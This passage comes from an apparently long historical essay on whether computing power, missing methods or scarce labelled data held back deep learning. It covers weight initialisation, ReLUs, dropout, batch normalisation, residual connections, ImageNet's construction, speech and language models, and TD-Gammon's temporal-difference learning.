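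Glorot and Bengio tested the rule on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. For one task, Shapeset, a program drew one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses in 32 × 32 images and could generate unlimited examples. The table shows test errors on this task and on three sets of real images. Softsign is the function x/(1 + |x|), an S-shaped curve that flattens more gradually than tanh.

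| Function and starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, old rule | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh, old rule | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign, old rule | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |

On Shapeset, the new rule for setting initial weights cut the tanh network's errors by over 40%. Replacing tanh with softsign and keeping the old initial weights did almost as well. On MNIST, the new rule led to only 12 fewer errors on 10,000 digits.

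The logistic network did little better on Shapeset than guessing among the nine possible answers. Early in training, the lower layers compute nothing useful, so gradient descent reduces their influence on the output by pushing the top hidden units towards zero. Tanh is steepest at an output of zero, but the logistic function is nearly flat there, so almost no error signal passes back through the units. Extra computation could solve this problem for the network with four hidden layers, which left this state after about 100 rounds of training, but the network with five never left it, even in Glorot and Bengio's long runs.

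Rectified linear units need a different rule. Such a unit outputs zero for a negative total, which happens about half the time, so E[x²] is only half the variance of the totals in the layer below. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore set ½ × n × Var[w] = 1, or

Var[w] = 2/n

With the earlier rule, a rectified network's signal would lose half its variance at each layer. The signal would shrink to about 1/2,000 of its proper size after 22 layers and about 1/33,000 after 30. In the experiments of He and colleagues, both rules worked for a 22-layer network, though it started to improve sooner with the new one. A 30-layer network failed to train with the earlier rule. It did train with the new one, but it still made more errors on ImageNet than a 14-layer network, 38.56% compared with 33.82%.

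AlexNet used neither rule. Its designers drew the starting weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in a later network with ten convolutional layers, this choice would weaken the gradient in the second layer by a factor of 17,000, but AlexNet had only five convolutional layers. The Swiss group's plain networks of 2010 happened to come close to Glorot and Bengio's rule. Their starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.029, and the rule gives 0.032 for layers of 1,000 tanh units.

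The derivation needs only basic statistics, and researchers had most of it before 2010. Hochreiter had analysed the shrinking signal in 1991, and *Efficient BackProp*, a 1998 chapter by LeCun and three co-authors, already scaled the starting weights to the number of inputs. Detecting the fault also takes little computation. One forward and backward pass through Glorot and Bengio's network takes about 30 million FLOP, which the Sun workstation that trained the zip-code network could have done in two minutes, given enough memory. Showing that the rule improved accuracy took much more. Five million weight updates with ten examples each took 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would have taken a 10-MFLOPS workstation nearly five years.

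### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, x). Its slope is 1 when x is positive, so an active unit does not weaken the error signal. Schmidhuber traces these units to a 1969 paper by Kunihiko Fukushima on extracting visual features.

Interest in rectifiers returned forty years later. In 2009 Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* that trained filters were only modestly better than random ones on Caltech-101 if the network included suitable non-linear steps. Their rectifier kept the absolute value of each signal instead of setting negative values to zero. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Hinton used rectified units in restricted Boltzmann machines. In 2011 Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep rectifier networks could reach their best performance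 without pretraining when they had many labelled examples.

The best-known measurement comes from the 2012 AlexNet paper, in which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and timed how long it took to reach a 25% error on the training images. It reached that error six times as fast with rectified units as with tanh. At the pre-2010 rate of growth in training compute, a sixfold speedup equaled about four and a half years of hardware progress. But the experiment did not show that a tanh network would have ended up less accurate.

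Schmidhuber accepts that ReLUs and dropout helped, but writes that they were "not really required to win vision contests" and that the important task was to speed up known methods with GPUs. His group's 2011 victories support this for small images, since those networks used a scaled tanh instead of ReLUs. He is also defending his own group's claim to have been first.

The exact shape of the function seems to matter only moderately. Kaiming He and colleagues let each network learn a slope for negative totals instead of fixing it at zero. In a 14-layer network, this reduced the error on ImageNet from 33.82% to 32.64%.

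Slow computers cannot explain why researchers ignored ReLUs for so long. The logistic function and tanh require an exponential, while a ReLU requires only a comparison with zero, so it would have been especially attractive on a slow machine. Researchers' beliefs about smooth functions are a better explanation. Backpropagation needs a slope, and max(0, x) has no defined slope at its corner at zero. Even in 2011, Jarrett and colleagues rounded off the corners of one of their functions so that gradients would pass through it easily.

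### Dropout

Dropout addresses overfitting, not fading signals. For each training example, the program switches off a random half of the units in a layer, so no unit can rely on any other being present. After training, it uses all the units but halves their outputs, which keeps the totals in the next layer about the same as during training.

Hinton and four colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. The best published result then for a plain network on MNIST, without distorted digits or pretraining, was 160 errors out of 10,000. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

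Schmidhuber describes dropout as a variant of the stochastic delta rule, a method Stephen Hanson published in 1990 that adds random noise to the weights during training. Dropout takes a few lines of code and very little arithmetic, although its noise usually makes training need more passes through the data. The zip-code network would have been a natural place to try dropout, since the network did far better on its training digits than on new ones. Of the six changes, dropout probably best suited the small datasets of 1990.

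Dropout soon stopped being essential. He and colleagues used it in two layers of the networks they trained in February 2015, but the same four researchers left it out of the networks they entered in the ImageNet contest later that year.

### Batch normalisation

A rule for the starting weights fixes the strength of the signals only at the start, and training then changes the weights. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, corrects the signals throughout training. The program processes a group of examples at once, called a mini-batch. For each unit, it computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the totals across the mini-batch and replaces each total x with

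x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It then passes on γx̂ + β, where γ and β are two numbers that the network learns, so that a unit can return to a different scale if that works better.

Suppose a unit's totals for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the weights had been ten times smaller, the totals would have been 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the normalised values would have been practically the same. A poor choice of starting weights therefore does much less damage.

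Ioffe and Szegedy reported that, with batch normalization, a leading ImageNet network reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. By the same conversion as before, this saving was equivalent to six to seven years of hardware growth at the pre-2010 rate.

Computers in 1990 could have handled the arithmetic of batch normalisation, and in 1998 Nicol Schraudolph published partial forerunners of it, methods for centring the signals and gradients in a network around zero. But batch normalisation needs mini-batches, and the Bell Laboratories group had found it much faster to adjust the weights after every image. Mini-batches became standard largely because they keep a parallel processor busy. LeCun wrote in 2019 that there was no other reason to process examples in groups. In this case the new hardware did encourage the method, by changing how researchers organised their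 training.

### Residual connections

By 2015, better starting weights and batch normalisation allowed researchers to train networks with dozens of layers, but beyond a certain depth, adding layers made the results worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that the deeper networks also made more errors on their training images, which ruled out overfitting as the cause. A 34-layer network can in principle match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the others pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find this solution or anything as good.

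Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here F is whatever the layers in the group compute. To pass the input on unchanged, the layers only have to make F zero, which is easier to learn than copying x through several non-linear steps. The connection also helps the error signal. The slope of y with respect to x is F′(x) + 1, so the signal gets through even where F′ is close to zero. Adding x requires no extra weights and almost no arithmetic, so the comparison with plain networks was unusually clean:

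| Layers | Plain network, ImageNet error | Residual network, ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

These are top-1 errors, which count an image as wrong unless the network's first answer is correct. The residual connections made almost no difference to the final error at 18 layers, though they sped up training. At 34 layers they reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points.

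The contrast was greater on CIFAR-10. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while a residual network of the same depth had an error of 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers fitted its training images almost perfectly, but its test error was higher, at 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports a similar effect in simplified networks. Increasing the depth from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error after a fixed number of passes by 3.54 in the plain networks and by 1.51 in the residual ones. Part of this difference may be due to step size, because the 44-layer plain network trained only with steps a tenth as large as those of the others and so progressed more slowly.

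Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients caused the problem, because their plain networks used batch normalisation and had gradients of a healthy size. They suspected instead that deep plain networks improve exponentially slowly during training. Training for three times as long did not help, and they concluded that more training was not a feasible solution. A factor of three is tiny compared with the growth in computing power since 1990, but if the slowdown is exponential in depth, even a much larger factor would allow only a few more layers.

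Residual connections also saved computation. Kaiming He and colleagues' 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a leading network from 2014. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses, was 4.49%, compared with about 7.1% for VGG-19.

Statistics textbooks of the 1990s already described networks with a direct connection from input to output. LSTM's memory cell, which also carries a value forward by addition, dates from the same decade. In May 2015, Schmidhuber's group published highway networks, which applied the LSTM principle to ordinary layered networks. They multiply the added input by a gate, and a residual network is the special case in which the gate is always open. Highway networks came eighteen years after LSTM, and for most of that time few researchers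 were training ordinary networks deep enough to need them.

### How the fixes replaced one another

Researchers also found other ways to make deep networks easier to train. In 2014 Simonyan and Zisserman had trouble training their deepest networks, including VGG-19, from scratch, so they first trained a shallower network and used its layers as a starting point. GoogLeNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest, had extra outputs in the middle of the network so that the error signal had a shorter distance to travel. Kaiming He and colleagues' rule for setting initial weights made both measures less necessary.

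In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017), Jeffrey Pennington, Samuel Schoenholz and Surya Ganguli started networks from orthogonal weight matrices. Every singular value of such a matrix is 1, so repeated multiplication can change a signal's direction but not its length. Deep tanh networks that started this way learned much faster than networks that preserved their signals less well. ReLU networks could not gain the same benefit, because they discard about half of each signal. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional networks and trained some with 10,000 layers, without batch normalisation or residual connections.

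Normalisation also turned out to be replaceable. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Jiachen Zhu and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with tanh(αx), where α is a number the network learns. The networks did about as well as before or better. They still had residual connections, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can do without all such components.

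A very deep network therefore needs some way of keeping its signals steady, but researchers can choose among several. The 30-layer network of February 2015 also showed that a network can be trainable without producing better results. A network of AlexNet's depth needed even less. The Swiss group trained networks with up to nine hidden layers using a scaled tanh and small random weights, both available in the 1990s.

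### Did slow computers hide the solutions?

All six ideas, or close relatives of them, existed well before the experiments that made them popular:

| Fix | Influential experiments | Earlier relative | In AlexNet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised pretraining | 2006 | Sequence chunker, 1991 | No |
| Rule for starting weights | 2010 and 2015 | *Efficient BackProp*, 1998 | No |
| ReLU | 2009 to 2012 | Fukushima, 1969 | Yes |
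| Dropout | 2012 | Stochastic delta rule, 1990 | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | 2015 | Centring methods, 1998 | No |
| Residual connections | 2015 | LSTM, 1997 | No |

These dates suggest that researchers mainly lacked knowledge, as McCarthy would have expected. The two ideas in AlexNet are the oldest in the table, and both are simple to program. A member of the Bell Laboratories group could have replaced the zip-code network's S-shaped function with max(0, x) and seen the result in three days. Each run took so long that the group would have noticed even a doubling of training speed.

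A less famous change, measuring error with cross-entropy instead of squared error, supports the same reading. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong answers more heavily, and Glorot and Bengio found that it worked much better for classification and left fewer flat regions in which training slows down. They pointed out that Sara Solla and colleagues had reported this in 1988. In the MNIST results that Hinton and colleagues collected in 2006, a plain network trained on squared error misread 2.95% of the digits, while two trained on cross-entropy misread about 1.5%. The networks differed in other ways too, but the better measure of error had been in print for 18 years and required almost no extra computation.

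However, researchers could not know that an idea mattered just because it had been published. The journals of the 1980s and 1990s contained many proposed improvements, and only experiments could identify the good ones. Glorot and Bengio's results show how misleading a small experiment could be. On MNIST, their rule for setting starting weights corrected 12 test digits in 10,000, which a researcher in 1998 might easily have attributed to chance. The large gain appeared on Shapeset, where one run would have taken a workstation of the period almost five years. The value of residual connections was even harder to see, since they made no difference to the final error at 18 layers. They did reduce it at 34 layers, but training that network took about seven times as much computation as training AlexNet.

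Researchers during the revival also described how computing speed limited experiments. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues did not try distorted digits, partly because their method for adjusting the whole network was too slow. Jarrett and colleagues' networks for Caltech-101 would have been impractical in the 1990s, because one pass through about 3,000 training images would have taken a 10-MFLOPS workstation roughly four days.

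The clearest case dates from 2015. In February, Kaiming He and colleagues reported that their very deep networks did worse than shallower ones, and they did not know why. They suggested that they might be adding layers in the wrong way, or that the task might not be complex enough. They had started to train some still deeper networks but stopped early because of a "limited time budget", since their large models took three to four weeks to train on four or eight GPUs. Once they had enough computing power to reproduce the problem at will, the same four researchers studied it systematically, and by December, ten months after the first report, they had published a remedy, residual connections.

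LeCun claims that software limits researchers' ideas as hardware does, and thinks people underestimate how much their tools influence them. He says that before the open-source libraries of the revival, much research in computer vision and machine learning was arguably confined to what people could easily program in Matlab, a language for numerical work. If so, part of what limited research was programming convenience rather than computer speed.

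The argument that compute limits discovery is strongest for very deep networks. Researchers had little reason to look for residual connections until they could train networks with more than 20 layers, and that required GPUs. But the breakthrough of 2012 used two older ideas and did not depend on residual connections or batch normalisation. Researchers could have tried those two ideas on small networks at any time after 1990, although small networks might not have shown how useful the ideas would become.

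The number of training runs a laboratory could complete limited how much of this it could have discovered by trial and error. Testing every combination of four changes (a rule for starting weights, ReLUs, dropout and batch normalisation) on the zip-code network takes 16 runs, or 48 if each combination is tried with three step sizes. At three days per run, the 48 runs would have taken less than five months on one 1989 workstation, or about two weeks on ten. That was feasible for a group that already suspected these four changes were the right ones to test. A group without that suspicion would have had to test dozens of other proposals in the same way, at three days a run.

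## Was labelled data scarcer than computing power?

For photographs, labelled data was about as scarce as computing power until ImageNet appeared in 2009. It was less scarce for speech and text. Researchers had hundreds of hours of transcribed speech by the early 1990s, and text needs no hand labelling when a network is trained to predict the next word. Yet neural networks did not become the main method in either field until computers were much faster.

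### The case for data

Schwarz (2025) writes in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, a university article on the origins of ImageNet, that data "was the missing ingredient". The best argument for this view comes from the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who in 2016 compared the dates of several well-known advances in AI with those of the algorithms and datasets behind them. On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old at the time of the advance, but the datasets were less than three. He concluded that datasets "might be the key limiting factor", a line Li and Deng (2017) quote in *Where have we been?*, their history of ImageNet.

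Photo recognition fits this pattern well. When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, convolutional networks were 23 years old and the contest was only two. But AlexNet's GPUs were also about two years old, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the data or the hardware mattered more.

The main image collections gave researchers little data to work with. Most of the figures for photographs come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

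| Collection | Year | Labelled images | Classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code digits | 1989 | 9,298 | 10 | 930 |
| MNIST digits | 1998 | 70,000 | 10 | 7,000 |
| Caltech-101 photographs | 2004 | About 9,000 | 101 | 90 |
| ImageNet, first release | 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 | 610 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 2012 | 21,738 | 20 | 1,090 |
| ImageNet contest | 2012 | 1,431,167 | 1,000 | 1,430 |

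These totals include test images. The contest used only part of ImageNet, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that people often confuse the two.

MNIST had about five times as many images per class as the 2012 ImageNet contest, but digits vary much less than photographs. A few thousand examples of a 7 cover most of the ways people write it, while a few dozen pictures of a dog do not cover the range of breeds, poses and backgrounds.

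Unchecked pictures were easier to get. In 2008 the TinyImages collection had 80 million, which a program had gathered by entering words into search engines. Each picture was only 32 × 32 pixels, and Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) estimated in *ImageNet* that only 10% to 25% of them showed what the search word named.

### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li made Caltech-101 as a doctoral student, checking the pictures herself over a few months. According to Fortune (2025), she later called the datasets of that time "tiny". In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) write that she began by assuming that even the best algorithm would fail on new images if its training data did not reflect the real world. They cite an estimate that a six-year-old has seen about 3,000 different objects. Most of their colleagues worked on algorithms, so the emphasis on data was "fairly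 contrarian".

Li began the project at Princeton in 2007. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, in which "husky" comes under "working dog" and "dog". WordNet had about 80,000 noun categories, and she wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them, or about 50 million in all.

Her team collected candidate pictures from several search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand per query, so the team added related words, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category, most of them wrong.

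People then had to check them. Li and Deng estimated the work for 40,000 categories, with 10,000 candidates each, three people per picture and two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

This is 19 years of continuous work, or more than 80 years at 40 hours a week. At $10 an hour, the wages would be about $1.7 million. The team considered letting programs choose the pictures, but decided that the resulting dataset could be no better than the best algorithms of the day.

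The solution was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for hiring people to do small tasks online. According to Li's (2010) slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, the collection grew from no images in July 2008 to 3 million in December 2008 and 11 million in April 2010. About 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on it. Paying them still kept Li's laboratory "on the knife-edge of our finances" for two years, she wrote in her memoir (quoted in Understanding AI).

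Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. Some made mistakes or misunderstood the definition, so the team combined several people's votes. At least ten people first judged a sample of pictures from each category, so that the team could estimate how reliable the votes were. For example, two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The program kept collecting votes on each picture until the probability was high enough. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were correct.

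Many colleagues doubted the effort was worthwhile. One mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. Olga Russakovsky, who later joined the project, told Schwarz that prestige came from building models and that most people did not see why a dataset would be intellectually interesting. The main vision conference of 2009 accepted the ImageNet paper only as a poster. After the disappointing contests of 2010 and 2011, Li began to wonder if the critics had been right.

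### Could someone have built it in the 1990s?

Understanding AI argues that even with a supercomputer, LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in the early 1990s, because collecting enough images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. But the labelling alone might have been affordable. AlexNet needed only the 1.28 million training images from the ImageNet contest, not the whole of ImageNet. The project estimated that between 10% and 26% of its search results were correct, so people would have had to check 5 to 13 million candidates. If three people checked each picture, at two pictures a second each, the work would take 2,100 to 5,300 hours in total, or one to three years for one person working full time. At a tenth of that speed it would take 10 to 27 years of work, which a government agency or a large company could still have paid for.

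The photographs themselves were harder to get. Li and Krishna attribute the supply to the growth of the internet and digital cameras, and by 2009 the website Flickr alone had more than 3 billion photos. In 1990 a laboratory would have had to find prints or slides and scan them. Storing them would also have been difficult, because 1.28 million uncompressed colour photographs at 256 × 256 pixels take up about 250 gigabytes, hundreds of times the capacity of a typical workstation's disk in 1990.

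### Large networks on small collections

If data was the real limit, a large network on fast hardware should still fail when trained on few photographs. *Deep Neural Networks for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2021) reports the general view that collections of 9,000 to 31,000 images, such as Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC, are too small to train a deep network from scratch without overfitting.

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus measured the effect of additional labelled data in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained a network much like AlexNet on Caltech-101, with 30 photographs per class, and it recognised 46.5% of the test images. When they trained the same design on ImageNet first and then retrained only its last layer on the Caltech photographs, it recognised 86.5%.

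The network trained from scratch also did much worse than the smaller one from LeCun's group, which had reached 69% on Caltech-101 by 2011. A bigger network was no help with only about 3,000 training photographs. More passes through them would hardly have helped either, because a network with tens of millions of weights can memorise that many. This is strong evidence that faster computers alone would not have solved photograph recognition. Distorting the images, which worked so well on digits, can shift or recolour the dog in a photograph but cannot supply pictures of other dogs.

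The ImageNet contest is the opposite test, because its training set stayed at about 1.2 to 1.3 million images while methods and machines improved. The winner's top-5 error still fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, so researchers in 2010 already had enough photographs for a far better result than anyone achieved that year.

### How accuracy grows with more data

In the five years to 2017, GPUs became more powerful and networks became larger, but the largest training set in common use did not grow. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tried a much larger one, JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. A program had labelled the images using information from the web, and about 20% of the labels were wrong.

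Sun and colleagues trained a residual network with 101 layers on JFT-300M and then retrained it for other tasks. On the ImageNet test, it reached a top-1 accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet. Using about 250 times as many images therefore improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

They also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Accuracy at finding objects in pictures rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points. The number of categories mattered little. With 30 million images, using all 18,000 categories instead of about a thousand raised the score only from 31.2 to 31.9 out of 100.

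However, the network made four passes through each subset, so ten times as many images also meant ten times as much computation. The logarithmic curve shows the combined effect of data and computing power. Another of their experiments helps to separate the two:

| First trained on | Training steps | Score for finding objects |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4 million | 27.4 |
| ImageNet | 5 million | 34.5 |
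| JFT-300M | 12 million | 35.0 |
| JFT-300M | 24 million | 36.1 |
| JFT-300M | 36 million | 36.8 |

Each step processes the same number of images. After 12 million steps, JFT-300M was only half a point ahead, even though the network had done 2.4 times as much computation. Most of its advantage came from further training. The comparison is rough because the JFT labels were noisier and Sun and colleagues had based their settings on experience with about a million images.

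Larger networks also gained more from the extra data. Object detection improved by 3 points for a network with 152 layers but by 1.87 for one with 50. Using this much data took a lot of computing power. Four passes with the 101-layer network took two months on 50 GPUs, and Sun and colleagues had to stop before completing the ten passes they had planned.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how large a language model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a fixed amount of computation. They trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that as computing power grows, the size of the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a network with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces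 of words. It outperformed an earlier network that had used about the same amount of computation but, with 280 billion weights and only 300 billion tokens, had been trained on too little text for its size.

### Speech: plenty of data, few results

LeCun names speech recognition as one of the few tasks with large datasets before the internet. TIMIT, which dates from the late 1980s, contains 6,300 sentences read by 630 people, with every speech sound labelled. Switchboard, which Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991, contains about 2,400 telephone conversations. If a lack of labelled data had been the main obstacle, neural networks should have succeeded first in speech recognition.

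Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan, whose book *Connectionist Speech Recognition* appeared in 1994, developed the leading method. Speech recognisers of the time used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each standing for a sound or part of one. For every hundredth of a second or so, the model needs to know how likely the recorded sound x would be in each state q. Bourlard and Morgan used a network that estimates the reverse, the probability of each state given the sound, and converted it with Bayes' rule:

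p(x|q) / p(x) = p(q|x) / p(q)

Suppose the network gives "s" a probability of 0.3 and silence a probability of 0.4. If "s" makes up 5% of all speech and silence 20%, dividing each probability by the matching share gives 6 for "s" and 2 for silence, so the sound itself is better evidence for "s" than for silence.

These hybrid systems worked but did not replace the standard method, which described the sounds of each state with a mixture of bell curves. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), by Hinton and researchers from four speech groups, says that networks with one hidden layer did not improve on this method by enough to challenge it. The paper adds that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could train networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of data.

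In *Size Matters* (1999), Dan Ellis and Morgan tested what limited the hybrid systems by training networks with 500 to 4,000 hidden units on 9 to 74 hours of broadcast news. Errors fell most when they increased both the network and the data. For a fixed training time, about 25 training examples per weight worked best, so more data was useful only with the computing power to process it.

The breakthrough came on the old TIMIT recordings, in which a recurrent network from 1994 had misidentified 26.1% of the speech sounds. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton reduced this to 23.0% in 2009 with a deep pretrained network, and to 20.7% in a 2012 paper. The 2012 review reports that a deep network with random starting weights had an error rate of 23.4%, compared with 22.4% for a pretrained network of the same depth. Pretraining therefore accounted for only part of the improvement. Hinton's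 group had trained its network on Nvidia GPUs, and he told an audience of a thousand researchers to buy some.

Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft got a larger improvement on telephone conversations in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011). They trained their network on 309 hours of Switchboard recordings. The standard method, trained on the same recordings, got 27.4% of words wrong on a test set of other calls, and their network got 18.5% wrong. On a second test, a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units had an error rate of 24.2%, and one with seven such layers had 17.1%. According to LeCun, companies were using deep networks for speech on Android phones and other products within 18 months of the first large gains.

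The seven-layer network had about 45 million weights, and 309 hours of speech contain about 111 million examples at 100 per second. One pass through them therefore takes 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 95 years on a 10-MFLOPS workstation. Even an older design, with a single layer of 2,048 hidden units and about 50 outputs, would have taken two years per pass. A SPERT-2 board from Morgan's institute, running at full speed, could have cut that to about 12 days, but one pass with the deep network would still have taken a year and a half.

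In speech recognition, then, computing power limited progress more than data did. The improvement also depended on new methods, including pretraining and an output layer with over 9,000 states, so it supports the weak form of the compute-bottleneck thesis better than the strong form.

### Text: data that labels itself

A network that predicts the next word needs no human labels, because the text already contains that word. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues at the University of Montreal built such a network and described it in 2000, then at length in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). The network learned a list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. It combined the lists for the last few words to predict the next one.

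Bengio and his colleagues measured the results by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words, the network's perplexity was 252, compared with 312 for the best method based on counting word sequences. On about 14 million words of news from the Associated Press, the figures were 109 and 117.

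The news experiment ran for three weeks on 40 processors and completed only five passes through the text. Training on the smaller corpus had needed 10 to 20 passes. Bengio and his colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the news text, and suggested that this might be because they had stopped so early. They had more text than they could fully use. By Epoch AI's estimate, the training would have taken a 10-MFLOPS workstation more than five years.

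### Why the two shortages are hard to separate

Training on a dataset ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computation if the network grows in proportion. Even the small zip-code network of 1989 would have needed about 17 months on its Sun workstation to make 23 passes through 1.28 million images the same size as its digits. Its designers would have had little use for a larger dataset.

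Methods other than neural networks also needed computing power. In 2010 Li's team trained support vector machines on half of a set of 9 million ImageNet pictures in 10,000 categories. The simplest version took about one processor-year and a more accurate one took six, so each experiment ran for weeks on a cluster. The best accuracy was 6.4%. A 1990s laboratory could not have run this experiment even if it had had the pictures, and would have had little reason to collect them.

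Cheaper chips also helped to create the data, because digital cameras, websites, search engines and the home computers of Mechanical Turk workers all depended on them. A defender of Moravec could therefore argue that the shortage of photographs was indirectly a shortage of computing power. But his thesis concerns the machines on which researchers ran their programs, and a faster computer in LeCun's laboratory would not have put billions of photographs online. If "computing power" also includes everyone else's cameras and computers, the thesis can explain almost any shortage of data and becomes much harder to test.

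## Why did TD-Gammon's success not carry over to chess and Go?

In the early 1990s a neural network called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself on an IBM workstation, and it became nearly as good as the best human players. Researchers who tried the same approach on chess and Go in the following years got much weaker programs. Backgammon needed unusually little computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, training AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took about 100 million times as much computation as training TD-Gammon. AlphaGo also relied on a method of searching ahead that researchers developed only in 2006.

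Games are a useful test of the compute-bottleneck thesis because a program can generate its own labelled data by playing against itself. The rules determine the result of every game, so the amount of data is limited only by how many games the computer can play. The reason TD-Gammon's success did not carry over to chess and Go must therefore have been a lack of computing power, the learning method or something about the games.

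### Learning from successive predictions

A program that loses a 50-move game has to work out which moves caused the loss. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in general form in 1988, does this by comparing each prediction with the next one. The network estimates White's chance of winning from each position. If the estimate jumps from 55% to 65% a move later, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program adjusts the network's weights to raise it, without waiting for the game to end.

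Sutton's rule, TD(λ), changes each weight w after step t by

Δw = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Pₜ is the estimate for position t, and gₜ, which backpropagation computes, is the rate at which that estimate would rise with w. The constant α sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. After the last position, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if not) replaces the next prediction.

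Suppose α is 0.1 and λ is 0.7, and the gradients for one weight at the first three positions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The estimate then rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The sum in brackets is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.468, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.468, or about 0.005. All three gradients are positive, so this small change raises the estimates for all three positions. The gradient at the most recent position counts most because λ does not reduce it.

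### Backgammon on a workstation

There was little theoretical reason to expect temporal-difference learning to work in a real game. Mathematicians had proved convergence only for linear networks, and the training time might have grown exponentially with the length of a game. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, tried it on backgammon at IBM. The network had 198 inputs, which recorded the number of checkers each side had at each place and whose turn it was. It had up to 40 hidden units and four outputs, for a win or a double-value win by either side. To choose a move, the program evaluated the position after every legal move and picked the best. It started with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play.

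Self-play was a better source of training data than human labels in Tesauro's tests against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. With random weights, a network won about 1% of its games. After 200,000 games of self-play, the network with 40 hidden units won 66.2%. The best network of the same type trained on a human expert's choices in over 15,000 positions won 59.4%.

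The network chose good moves even though its estimates of the chance of winning were often wrong by 10 percentage points. Tesauro illustrates this with two moves that win 84.6% and 84.0% of the time. A network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% picks the right one. The positions a program has to choose between are usually so similar that its errors largely cancel out when it compares them.

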